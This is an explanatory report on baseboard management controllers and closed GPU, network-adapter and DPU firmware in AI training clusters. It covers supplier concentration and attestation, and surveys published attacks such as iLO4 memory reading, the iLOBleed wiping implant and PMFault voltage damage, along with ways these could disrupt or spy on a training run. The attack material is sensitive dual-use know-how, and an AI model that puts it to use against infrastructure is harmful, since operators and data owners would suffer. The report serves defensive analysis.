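# Baseboard management controllers and closed device firmware in AI clusters

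## The computers beneath the operating system in an AI cluster

A server in a data centre is several computers in one case. The largest, the host, consists of the main processors, their memory and the operating system, and it runs the owner's programs. Smaller processors on the same board and on the cards in its slots start the machine, measure its temperature, switch its power and move its data. Each of them runs firmware, which is software stored in the device's own memory chip. Firmware starts the device and runs it below the operating system, so wiping the disks and installing a fresh operating system leaves the firmware unchanged. Suppliers usually ship firmware as machine code and keep the source code private.

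The baseboard management controller (BMC) has the widest reach of these smaller computers. It sits on the server board, is always on, and lets administrators turn the server on or off, monitor it, update it and reinstall its software remotely. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), nearly every enterprise server contains a BMC, which has its own firmware, operating system, network stack and IP address. Administrators send it commands through one of two standard protocols, IPMI or the newer Redfish. The commands travel over a management network, which careful operators keep separate from the network that carries users' data.

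An AI cluster joins thousands of servers, called nodes, to train or run one model together. These nodes contain computers that an ordinary office server lacks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic of training, and each has firmware and small control processors inside the chip. Network adapters carry the results between nodes. Some nodes also have a data-processing unit (DPU), a network adapter card with its own processors and operating system, which makes it a second server inside the node. Nvidia's *Firmware Compatible Products* lists a version of the BlueField-3 DPU with 16 processor cores, 48 gigabytes of memory and its own baseboard management controller (BMC).

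Three mechanisms control which firmware these devices run and what an owner can learn about it. A firmware signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a private key approved an image and that nobody has altered it since. A device that enforces signatures rejects any image without a valid one. A root of trust is the first component in a device, fixed in hardware, that checks or measures everything loaded after it. Attestation is a signed report from the device stating which firmware it has loaded. The owner compares that report with a reference measurement, the published hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) of an approved image. When all of this works, the owner knows that the device is running what the supplier approved, but neither a signature nor a matching hash shows what the approved image does.

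A state that builds an AI project on imported machines therefore depends on code it cannot read, running at a level from which someone could spy on a training run or stop it. Whether the state can verify the firmware, replace it, or at least limit the damage it could do depends partly on how many controllers there are, how many kinds of firmware they run, and how many companies supply them.

### How many controllers one rack contains

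Large Nvidia clusters are usually built from racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. Nvidia calls the 2024 generation GB200 NVL72 and its successor GB300 NVL72. Published counts of the BMCs in such a rack differ, even when they come from the same company.

Aspeed, the Taiwanese firm that designs most of the world's BMC chips, told the Taipei Times in November 2024 that a GB200 NVL72 rack takes 87 of them, against 12 in a rack of servers with previous-generation H100 chips. In May 2025 it told the same newspaper that a GB300 rack takes 71, said the GB200 rack was similar, and put the H100 rack at 15. Aspeed's investor slides also vary. The deck for the second quarter of 2024 lists 87 for the full rack and 39 and 49 for two smaller variants with 36 GPUs, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026). Another deck that Quartr summarised lists "up to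 81". Alibaba Cloud's engineers give the highest count for the GB200 rack, at 98.

Much of the spread probably comes from what people order and what they count. The server maker GIGABYTE describes a GB300 rack with 18 compute trays (each a node with four GPUs), nine switch trays that connect the GPUs, six power shelves and two switches for the management network. Each compute tray has one BlueField-3 DPU. Nvidia's firmware lists show two management controllers per compute tray, one for the whole tray and one for the GPU side, and the DPU adds a third. The following running totals cover trays with one DPU and trays with two.

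| Parts included | One DPU per compute tray | Two DPUs per compute tray |
|---|---|---|
| 18 compute trays | 54 | 72 |
| and 9 switch trays | 63 | 81 |
| and 6 power shelves | 69 | 87 |
| and 2 management switches | 71 | 89 |

Aspeed's 71, 81 and 87 all appear in the table. The table's breakdown is a reconstruction, since Aspeed gave the newspaper only totals, and with so many small numbers to add, some of the agreement could be luck. Alibaba Cloud's 98 does not fit. Its engineers wrote that every functional sub-board now needs its own BMC, which suggests a more inclusive count. A high count also helps to sell the cheaper BMC chip they were presenting, which Alibaba had designed.

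The jump from 12 or 15 BMCs per rack to 71 or more looks steeper than it is because the newer racks hold more GPUs. If an H100 rack holds four servers of eight GPUs, a common arrangement, it has one BMC for every two or three GPUs, while the newer rack has about one per GPU. The increase disappears when BMCs are counted per dollar spent, according to Aspeed's own comparison. Quartr reports that H100 servers were among the systems in that comparison with the most BMCs per million dollars.

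The nearest public figure for Nvidia's 2026 rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is 120 chips per rack, though it may not refer to that rack. *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120* (Liu, May 2026) reports this as the count of Nuvoton, a rival of Aspeed. One reason to expect growth is that network adapters such as Nvidia's ConnectX-9 increasingly ship with a BMC on board, as *The $7 Trillion Control Problem* (Philhower, 2026) notes. Philhower is a marketing manager at AMI, which sells BMC firmware.

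According to Philhower, single clusters now exceed 100,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,389 racks, which hold some 25,000 compute trays. Such a cluster would have roughly 99,000 BMCs by Aspeed's figure of 71 per rack, 136,000 by Alibaba Cloud's figure of 98, or 167,000 if the correct figure is 120. These totals exclude the storage servers, login machines and network equipment outside the GPU racks, most of which also have BMCs. An inspector who spent ten minutes on each controller would need 16,500 hours for the lowest total, or about nine working years, so any check that a state wants to repeat has to run automatically.

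### The firmware in one node

Other devices besides BMCs also have firmware. Nvidia's release notes for the DGX GB200 NVL72, the version of the rack it sells under its own name, list a version number for every component that an operator may have to update (Nvidia, 2026). The main entries are listed below.

| Part of the rack | Firmware | What the component does |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | BMC | Manages the tray |
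| | HMC | Second management controller, for the GPU side |
| | GPU firmware | Starts the GPU and runs its internal controllers |
| | SBIOS | Starts the host's processors and hands over to the operating system |
| | External roots of trust, one for the BMC and one for the HMC | Check firmware before the component starts |
| | FPGA and CPLD | Programmable logic chips that handle power and control signals |
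| | ConnectX-7 | Network adapter |
| | BlueField-3 | DPU |
| Switch tray | BMC, SBIOS, a root of trust for each, FPGA, four CPLDs | The same tasks as in a compute tray |
| | NVOS | Operating system of the switch, which includes the switch chip's firmware |
| Power shelf | Power supply firmware | Controls the conversion of current |
| | Power management controller firmware | Monitors and commands the supplies |

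A compute tray alone has ten separately versioned pieces of firmware. Older designs with eight GPUs in a box have more, because they contain more chips from other companies. Nvidia's *Version 25.02.5* has more than twenty entries for one such node, the DGX B200. They include firmware for switch chips from Broadcom, signal-boosting chips from Astera Labs, a network chip from Intel, and power supplies from two Taiwanese manufacturers, Delta and LiteOn. The Delta power supply alone has three firmware versions. To find out everything that runs in this box, its owner would have to deal with Nvidia and at least five other suppliers.

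The images vary widely in size, and so does the work of examining them. According to Nvidia's manual for the switch, the firmware for a root of trust in a switch tray takes up 225 kilobytes, while the NVOS operating system takes up 2.3 gigabytes, about ten thousand times as much. Operators install the images in a fixed order and then cycle the power, which means taking the rack out of service.

Nvidia issued six releases for the GB200 rack between June 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. The version tables in Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases* show that network adapter firmware changed in all five updates after the initial release and GPU firmware in four, while the logic chip beside the HMC kept the same version throughout. By mid-2026 Nvidia had issued a later release for the rack. If a state spent a year examining one set of GPU and adapter images, its operators would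 have replaced that firmware long before the examination ended, unless the state had chosen to hold back updates and leave bugs unfixed.

One of the faults that Nvidia corrected in March 2026 appeared only after a system had run for 60 days or more. An overflow in the GPU microcode that manages the links between GPUs could make the GPU driver hang, which could stop a machine in the middle of a job. The overflow was an accidental programming error in firmware that customers could not edit, and the fix came in an image that Nvidia had written and signed.

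Nvidia delivers most of this firmware in signed bundles, and the bundles for the compute trays come with a file of reference measurements for attestation. The GB300 release does too, and Nvidia supplies its certificate and public key alongside. However, the GB200 notes list no such file for the power shelves or for the switch tray's four CPLDs. For network adapters, Nvidia plans to stop including the measurements with the firmware and to direct customers to its own online service instead, according to Nvidia's *Changes in This Release*. The owner of a cluster cut off from the internet will need some way to bring those measurements in. In either case, Nvidia writes the firmware, signs it and publishes the hash that the owner checks it against.

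### Who supplies the chips and the code

Most BMC chips come from Aspeed, a small company founded in 2004 that had 125 employees in November 2023 and outsources its manufacturing. The Taipei Times put its share of the world market at 70 percent in 2024, while Alibaba Cloud's engineers wrote that a single vendor, which they did not name, had about 90 percent. The gap may reflect growth. An investment blog, brodoginvestment, in *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*, relays a broker's forecast that Aspeed's share would rise from about 70 percent to 84 percent in 2026, though that is thin evidence. The gap may also depend on whether the count includes controllers that some server brands build for themselves. On either figure, a server buyer who does not ask about the BMC will most likely get an Aspeed chip.

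The same chip also stays in use for years. Aspeed launched the AST2600 in 2019, and ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems* reported that it was still the most popular BMC in 2024. In August 2025 Donald Shannon, an Nvidia engineer, submitted code to the Linux project for a BMC board built around the AST2600. The board belongs to the VR144NVL platform, and Nvidia has since renamed Vera Rubin NVL144 as Vera Rubin NVL72. So a chip from 2019 manages Nvidia's 2026 platform as well as many ordinary servers. A flaw in the silicon itself would affect both, and a firmware update could not remove it. Aspeed's chairman, Chris Lin, told the Taipei Times that Nvidia regards the part as essential yet "inexpensive". Analysts cited by TrendForce expect the rack that contains it to cost about 7.8 million dollars.

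Alternatives to Aspeed's BMCs exist on a smaller scale. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Dell have proprietary controllers, called iLO and iDRAC. Some Chinese companies make BMCs for their home market, and a newer firm, Axiado, is trying to win large data-centre operators as customers. Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, developed a BMC chip with Microsoft and was preparing it for mass production in early 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC*. *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company expects new customers, both cloud providers and startups, to raise its shipments in 2027. Demand for Aspeed's chips remains strong, however. By September, its orders for 2027 already exceeded its expected revenue for all of 2026, according to *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease* (Han, 2026).

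Supply is also tight. In April 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) found that lead times for BMC chips had lengthened from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks. Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026) attributes the delay to limited foundry capacity and to manufacturers prioritizing more profitable AI orders. Five months later, Han reported that the bottlenecks were easing. A government that wanted a few thousand boards with an unusual controller would compete for manufacturers' attention with customers who order millions.

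A BMC's firmware often comes from a different company than its chip. AMI, based in Georgia in the United States, sells BMC firmware under the name MegaRAC to server makers, which put it into products under their own brands. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Asrock, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies with AMI's code in their devices. HPE and Dell are on the list even though both have controllers of their own, so a server's brand doesn't reliably show whose firmware a particular model runs. AMI also sells an add-on that lets a BMC manage up to 255 GPUs, described in its *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024).

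The flaw that SecurityWeek reported shows how one supplier's mistake spreads. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found it in MegaRAC and confirmed it in servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. AMI wrote a patch, but each manufacturer had to build it into its own firmware and release an update before server owners could install it. A state that had split its order among those four brands to avoid depending on one company would still have had the flaw in every part of its cluster, and would have received the updates on four different dates.

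Many BMCs now run some version of OpenBMC, an open-source project, which makes the BMC more open than the rest of the node. But vendors have adapted OpenBMC into dozens of versions, and Philhower cites a project maintainer's estimate that one high-end AI rack can run roughly 60 different builds. AMI sells a unified version as the fix, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even with only a few builds, though, an owner who read the project's public source code would not be reading exactly what is on the chip, which contains a vendor's modified build.

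Taiwanese manufacturers then assemble the hardware. TrendForce names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as major partners for the Vera Rubin racks, and Nvidia says more than 50 companies are preparing for the rack design. Quanta makes servers for Nvidia and is one of Aspeed's biggest customers. Lin also credits it with producing the world's first BMC in 2004.

A single controller in a rack may therefore pass through five companies before a state takes delivery. Aspeed designs the chip and a foundry makes it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company will make the next model, the AST2700. Quanta or one of its competitors mounts the chip on a board. AMI, Nvidia or the server brand prepares the firmware, often from OpenBMC code written partly by engineers at rival companies. In a DGX system, Nvidia signs the firmware, and the buyer's contract is with Nvidia or a reseller. The buyer has no agreement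 with Aspeed or the foundry, and usually none with whoever wrote the code.

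## What a baseboard management controller can do to its server

Whoever controls a BMC's firmware controls a working computer inside the server. Its designers gave it wide powers so that administrators would rarely have to go to the server in person. Some of these powers are ordinary product features, researchers have demonstrated others on particular models, and a few remain unproven.

### A separate computer that starts first

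A BMC has its own processor, working memory, flash chip and list of user accounts. According to Moore in *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on BMC security, an auxiliary supply powers the BMC whenever the server has mains power, so the BMC boots before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down. An administrator who shuts down a suspect server therefore leaves its BMC on and reachable over the network unless they also cut the mains power.

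A BMC's software is often a fairly ordinary Linux system. In *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, Iooss (2019) took apart the firmware of Dell's iDRAC 8 and found a Linux kernel, standard open-source components and a web server that ran with full privileges. HPE's iLO4 instead runs a commercial operating system called Integrity, according to *Subverting your server through its BMC* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018). In either case the BMC keeps its own accounts, so deleting someone's login from the host leaves their BMC login in place. Security software installed on the host does not run on the BMC.

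### How the BMC connects to the host

Moore surveyed the channels between a baseboard management controller and its server and concluded that neither computer authenticates the other. Which one controls the other depends on the channel.

The system interface is a slow channel on the server board that carries IPMI commands from the host's operating system to the BMC. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can use it to add a BMC account, change a BMC password or load new BMC firmware, all without a BMC login. Moore explains that in OpenBMC, commands on this channel belong to no login session and get administrator privileges by default. An optional filter can limit which commands are accepted. HPE's equivalent channel logs the host in automatically. In an AI cluster, an intruder who gained administrator rights on one node through a flaw in ordinary software could use this channel to get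 into the BMC and stay there.

Aspeed's older AST2400 and AST2500 chips are even more exposed, because they contain hardware bridges through which the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory. Researchers made this public in 2019 under the name Pantsdown. Firmware can disable the bridges, but the chips ship with them enabled. Chamorro and Weekly report in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that some firmware versions on Cloudflare's Quanta-built servers had the flaw and others did not, so the company had to check its fleet and install a patch.

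Virtual USB works in the opposite direction, from BMC to host. The BMC appears to the host as a keyboard, a mouse and a disk drive, and the host treats them like devices that someone has plugged in, without verifying who is typing. If Secure Boot is on, only signed software can start the machine, so the host can reject an unsigned system on the virtual disk. Dell's iDRAC also supplies virtual disks during start-up, and according to Moore the host runs maintenance software from them before any operating system loads. An attacker who controlled the iDRAC would therefore supply some of the first code that the host runs.

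The BMC is often connected to the server's PCIe bus, the fast bus that also carries GPUs and network adapters, because it provides the server's basic display. Devices on this bus can read and write the host's memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). They don't need credentials to do this, but the host can use an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) to limit each device to certain areas of memory. Only some BMC models can use DMA.

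The BMC also sends commands over slower buses to temperature sensors, power supplies and voltage regulators. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) examined a Supermicro board on which the processor's voltage regulator accepted commands without checking where they came from. Components can also affect the BMC. It requests descriptions from network adapters, power supplies and GPUs over the platform management bus, and Moore notes that a component needs no credential beyond being on that bus. An attacker who has tampered with a network adapter could therefore use it to send the BMC a malformed description, to try to crash the BMC or take it over.

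A BMC's network port may be dedicated or shared. A dedicated port has its own cable and switch port, so the owner can apply separate rules to it. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network adapter, which sorts packets by address and virtual network. Both computers then sit behind one switch port, whose access rules were probably written only for the server. Many boards support both arrangements, and an IPMI command can switch between them. On Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, that command requires an administrator account, while on Huawei machines an operator account is enough. A cluster's owner therefore cannot assume that a BMC is on the management network just because a cable connects it to that network.

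### What control of a BMC gives

| Power over the host | Status |
|---|---|
| Switch it off, on, or reset it | Product feature |
| See its screen and type at its keyboard | Product feature |
| Start it from a different system image | Product feature |
| Install host firmware supplied by the vendor | Product feature |
| Open a command shell without a host password | Demonstrated, on a server with Secure Boot off |
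| Write directly to the host's firmware chip | Demonstrated, with AMI's BMC firmware |
| Read and write host memory | Demonstrated on HPE's iLO4, unproven on Dell's iDRAC 8 |
| Change the processor's voltage | Demonstrated on three older Supermicro boards |

An attacker with remote keyboard access through the BMC still has to get past the host's login prompt. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers did this. After taking over a BMC that ran AMI's firmware, they used the remote console to change how the host started and got a command shell without a host password. Secure Boot was off on that machine. If it had been on, the researchers wrote, an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC unless a password protected the host's firmware settings.

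The team then found a second route that did not depend on the console. The BMC could write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's firmware. The researchers tested this by changing stored settings and disabling Secure Boot. On such a server, the protection against a malicious boot image depends on a chip that the BMC can rewrite. Nvidia adds that its DGX H100 also relies on a BMC, and that the company rigorously evaluates these components even when outside vendors supply them.

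For a spy, the most useful thing a controller could do is read the server's memory, which holds unprotected encryption keys and passwords while the machine runs. The best demonstrations use HPE's iLO4. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues infected a Windows server with NotPetya, malware from 2017 that encrypts a disk's index and locks the machine. Through a modified iLO4, they read the encryption key from the locked server's memory, then altered the malware in memory so that it decrypted the disk. An attacker could have used the same access. According to the paper, the newer iLO5 has the same hardware feature.

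Copying speed limits what a thief could take this way. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports copying host memory through iLO4 at about one megabyte per second. At that rate a terabyte would take more than eleven days, but a key of a few dozen bytes would take less than a second. The researchers used a slow web interface and expected that others could build something faster. They also placed their own code in the host's running Linux kernel in under three minutes. Code in the kernel can use the host's fast network connection, which would remove the speed limit.

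Iooss, working for the French state cybersecurity agency ANSSI, looked for a similar path to host memory on a Dell PowerEdge R730 and did not find one. But the slides for the talk, *iDRACKAR* (Iooss, 2019), call it likely that an attacker could reach host memory by reprogramming a small controller on the PCIe link. Moore cites this work as showing the same access as on iLO4, but the paper does not support that.

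Aspeed's chips matter more for AI clusters than iLO4 does, and Moore describes accessing host memory from them as trickier. The host's IOMMU can block access, and gaining the necessary rights on the bus is harder on a newer Supermicro board with the AST2600, the chip on the Nvidia board from 2025. After weeks of testing many brands, Moore generally found it feasible to get from an ordinary login to full control of the BMC, hard to alter its firmware, and harder still to reach the host from there.

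### Why a reinstallation leaves an implant in place

Like other firmware, a BMC's code survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks, because the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate chip on the server board. Périgaud and colleagues observed that people usually replace the hard drives after a break-in, but few look for an implant in the hardware.

Updating the BMC may not remove an implant from its firmware. On iLO4, the firmware already on the chip receives the new image, checks its signature and writes it to flash, so an implant in that firmware can discard the update and report success. Signature checks at start-up did not rule out an implant either. The bootloader, the first program to run, checked the kernel, and the kernel checked everything else, but nothing checked the bootloader. An attacker who replaced it could make all the later checks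 pass.

In December 2021 the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz published an analysis of an implant in iLO firmware that used this kind of persistence in practice, which it named iLOBleed. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020. The implant was disguised as a module of the iLO firmware and wiped the server's disks at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the system would later lose everything again.

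The implant also blocked firmware updates while displaying a false new version number. HPE had redesigned the login page between versions, and Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reports that infected controllers showed the new number on the old page. The attackers could have avoided this mistake by copying the new design.

HPE's support staff told a customer that the implant exploited a flaw the company had fixed in 2017, and that iLO5 was not affected. An Amnpardaz employee disputed this in the same forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), writing that attacks had hit fully patched servers, including some with iLO5, although the implant had been found only on iLO4. Patching did not remove an existing implant, and an attacker could reinstall an old, vulnerable firmware version and break in through it. Périgaud and colleagues had independently found years earlier that iLO4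 accepted such downgrades. iLO5 could refuse them, but only if the owner turned that protection on.

The Record reported that nobody had identified the attacker or established how the implant first got in, and SecurityWeek noted that Amnpardaz shared no further information about the victims. The technical account comes mainly from Amnpardaz, but HPE accepted that the malware existed and named the flaw behind it. Amnpardaz later released a scanner so that others could check their own servers.

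iLO4 had no hardware root of trust, according to Eclypsium. Nvidia's GB200 compute trays have an external one for the BMC, which should make a copy of iLOBleed's method harder there. It would not necessarily stop every kind of implant. On about four generations of BMCs from a vendor left unnamed in the talk, Moore found that an attacker could hide code in a backup of the BMC's settings, which carried no signature. Once restored, the code ran at every start and survived a reset, and the firmware itself stayed unchanged. A check of the firmware image alone would have found nothing wrong.

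### Voltage control and the PMFault experiments

In 2023 Chen and Oswald, of the University of Birmingham, showed that an attacker who controlled a BMC could use it to cause physical damage. Their main test machine was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, a server board with an AST2400 and an Intel Xeon processor. The power management bus connected to both the BMC and the host, and the processor's voltage regulator had no fixed upper limit on its voltage. Anyone with administrator rights on the host could install modified firmware on the BMC. The danger came from how the board connected these parts, each of which worked roughly as its designer intended.

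Raising the voltage destroyed the processor. The researchers briefly set it to about 2.84 volts, above the rated maximum of 1.52, and within seconds the server would no longer start. They got the same result with a second, identical processor, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

Lowering the voltage made the processor calculate wrongly. The researchers used this against SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect a program even from the server's administrator. While a protected program computed digital signatures, they lowered the voltage until an error appeared. Of 253 attempts over about nine hours, 194 produced a wrong result, and 66 of those results were enough to work out the program's private key. Intel had blocked an earlier attack of this type, but its fix covered a different way of setting the voltage.

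Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when the researchers lowered their voltage remotely. On an ASRock board, the E3C246D4I-2T, the researchers could not set precise voltages, but they could cut the processor's power so that someone had to physically disconnect the machine to revive it. This would be a serious problem if it happened to thousands of servers rather than one.

Chen and Oswald told Intel and Supermicro about the problem in spring 2022. Intel replied that its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on the consequences for SGX. Supermicro confirmed the problem, said it was looking into fixes for its 11th-generation products, and lent the researchers a newer board, the X12DPi-NT6. The attack failed on that board, which already required signed BMC firmware and filtered commands to the power bus. The researchers still recommended regulators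 with a voltage limit built into the hardware, because a future flaw in the BMC's software could give attackers another way to reach the bus.

### Consequences for a long training run

The loss of nodes has the most evidence behind it. Switching a server off is a standard BMC function, iLOBleed destroyed data at real organisations, and PMFault destroyed processors in a laboratory. Losing one node also disrupts others, because the nodes in a large training run usually work in step. If one stops, the others have to wait or go back to the last saved copy of the model. If a run on 100,000 GPUs saves its state every hour, cutting power to one node at a random moment wastes about half an hour of work on every GPU, or 50,000 GPU-hours, not counting the restart. A few such cuts each week could be mistaken for ordinary hardware trouble.

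An attacker could also slow a run without stopping it. Moore found that BMC firmware from six vendors includes commands that limit the power and speed of AMD processors. The firmware lists these commands as available to ordinary user accounts, though Moore cautions that the privilege level a device enforces can differ from the listed one. If the commands work as listed, one throttled node could slow all the nodes waiting for it.

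It is well established that an attacker can steal data through a BMC, but there is little evidence that attackers have done so. Researchers have read host memory on iLO4, and Nvidia's team reached an unencrypted host disk through the BMC. An attacker with the same access to a training node could copy training data, or saved copies of the model as they passed through the host. None of these experiments read GPU memory, which holds most of the model during training. The attackers behind iLOBleed had full control of their victims' servers, but The Record reports that they seem to have used it only for destruction.

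Errors that nobody notices are the hardest effect of a BMC to establish. PMFault produced wrong results on a running processor, but Chen and Oswald were watching for them, and a voltage slightly too low crashed the machine, which any operator would see. The faults were also in a server processor, while GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training. They did not test whether a BMC could disturb a GPU's voltage in the same way.

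An attacker who wanted to corrupt a model and could place code in the host's kernel, as Synacktiv did through iLO4, would probably alter the training data or the training program rather than tamper with the voltage. This would let the attacker choose the change instead of relying on random faults, and it need not crash anything. None of these studies tried this on a training job, so they don't show how long an operator would take to notice.

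## Closed firmware in GPUs, network adapters and data-processing units

The model and the training data pass through the GPUs, network adapters and DPUs. They don't normally pass through the BMC, although it can switch a node off or change how it starts. Researchers who worked on BMCs had to search for a route from the BMC to valuable data, but malicious firmware in a GPU, network adapter or DPU would already be in a device that handles it.

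### The control processors inside an Nvidia GPU

An Nvidia GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, which run the owner's programs, and several small control processors, which run Nvidia's firmware. The older control processors are microcontrollers that Nvidia calls Falcons. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, they handle initialisation, power management and security tasks. Newer GPUs also have cores that use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence, but Nvidia's firmware for those cores is closed.

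Falcon code runs at one of three privilege levels. Code at the highest level can access nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware starts it only after checking its signature. Some jobs, such as setting up a write-protected region of the GPU's memory, require that level. The host's main processor cannot do them, so an administrator with full control of a server still has fewer rights on its GPUs than Nvidia's firmware has. Each Falcon also has a small copying engine that can access both the host's memory and the GPU's, though a protection unit on the chip limits which parts it can reach.

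Three control processors matter most on the H100 and on Blackwell, the GPU generation in the GB200 and GB300 racks. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's internal root of trust. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its memory and other resources while it runs. In confidential computing mode, the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the host encrypt what they send each other, and the Secure Processor (SEC2) checks commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory.

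Much of what the public knows about this division of labour comes from outsiders. Researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*) worked it out by recording the exchanges between Nvidia's driver and an H100, then comparing them with Nvidia's patents and talks. One question left open is which processor handles attestation. Nvidia's engineers said in a conference talk that the FSP does, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. The researchers note that the answer does not affect the design's security, because both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip. An inspector, however, would need to know which processor's firmware image to examine.

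### From power-on to a working GPU

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and the paper by Gu and colleagues together give the following order for an H100 or Blackwell GPU.

1. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host, and checks its own firmware. On boards with an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller checks that firmware as well.
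2. The host starts its operating system and loads the GPU driver, which waits for the FSP to finish.
3. The driver puts two signed images into the host's memory: a small loader and GSP-RM, the main management program. It then tells the FSP where to find the loader.
4. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
5. The loader copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
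6. GSP-RM takes over the management of the GPU, and the driver sends it requests from then on.

GSP-RM is unusual firmware because the GPU does not store it. The image is part of the driver package on the host's disk, and the driver supplies it to the GPU at each start. This helps an owner a little, because comparing one file across thousands of nodes is much easier than reading a flash chip on each board. However, the file on disk does not prove what the GPU loaded, which is what attestation is meant to establish.

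The signature checks also limit what a compromised BMC can do. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the BMC to load different firmware onto a GPU, and the checks at start-up are the main defence against such an attack.

On the earlier Ampere generation, the driver had to extract code from a chip on the GPU board and guide it through several stages on two processors. On newer GPUs, the driver sends one message and waits for an answer. This leaves fewer places for the host to interfere and fewer steps for an outsider to observe. Public accounts disagree about whether SEC2 has a role in starting the GSP on Blackwell. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it has none on the H100 or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found driver code that can start the GSP through SEC2 on Blackwell.

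### What Nvidia's open-source driver left closed

For many years Nvidia's Linux driver was closed and ran almost entirely on the host's processor. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of the driver's kernel modules, which run inside the operating system's core. By then it had split the driver's management program into two parts. Nvidia calls them CPU-RM, which runs on the host, and GSP-RM, which runs on the GPU, in a note reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The published source covers CPU-RM.

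File sizes give a rough idea of the split. threedots.ovh, a website with technical notes on Nvidia's hardware and drivers, lists the main compiled part of the kernel driver at 44 megabytes in the closed version and 6.3 megabytes in the open one. Only part of the 38-megabyte difference comes from code that moved to the GPU, because the closed version also contains firmware for other controllers and supports older GPUs that have no GSP.

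GSP-RM is still large for firmware. Phoronix counted 62 megabytes of GSP images for three generations of graphics cards. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists an installed size of about 61 megabytes for the GSP package of driver version 550, and a listing on mirrors.sunsite.dk gives about 103 megabytes for version 580. Each package contains images for several generations, so the growth may come from support for newer chips. A GPU loads only the image that fits it, but that image probably still takes up tens of megabytes, about a hundred times as much as the 225-kilobyte root-of-trust firmware in a switch tray. GSP-RM also does a wide range of work. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to it.

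The driver and GSP-RM also have to match. Phoronix notes that Nvidia does not keep the interface between them stable, so each new driver version brings revised firmware. A state therefore could not update the driver and keep using a GSP-RM image it had already examined.

Using an independent driver does not remove the GSP-RM firmware either. Nouveau, which volunteers and Linux companies wrote without Nvidia's source code, needs GSP-RM for the RTX 40 series and all later Nvidia GPUs. The newer open-source driver nova-core also loads it.

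Some owners would like to turn off the GSP firmware, usually because of faults. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Tianxiang asked how to do this after the driver logged a timeout while waiting for the GSP to respond. The reply was that the open kernel modules rely on the firmware and only the closed ones can run without it. Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, part of a current driver manual, describes a setting that disables it. Closed driver code on the host's processor then performs the GSP's tasks. Owners of GB200 and GB300 racks can't turn the firmware off, because Nvidia supports Blackwell GPUs only with the open modules.

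AMD's Linux driver is open source, but its GPUs also need firmware that AMD supplies as binary files. According to Phoronix, the files for about a decade of AMD graphics chips, including the Instinct accelerators for data centres, came to 80 megabytes. Nvidia's files for three generations came to 62 megabytes. AMD probably keeps more of its management code in the driver, where anyone can read it, than Nvidia does. However, a few kilobytes of firmware running at the highest privilege level could do as much harm as a large program.

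### Network adapters and the host's memory

A network adapter's firmware controls the path of every packet that enters or leaves the node. If software on the host has already encrypted the traffic, malicious firmware can read only its size, timing and destination. Traffic between GPUs in a training run is often unencrypted because encryption would slow it down. Some adapters, including Nvidia's ConnectX models, can encrypt traffic themselves, but the data then reaches the adapter unencrypted. Malicious firmware could copy, alter or drop this data.

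An adapter also needs direct memory access (DMA), which lets it write incoming data to the host's memory and read outgoing data from it. Otherwise, the host's processor would have to copy every arriving packet into memory, which would be far too slow at the speeds of an AI cluster. In many training clusters, the adapter also reads and writes GPU memory directly, so data moves from one GPU to another without passing through either host's processor.

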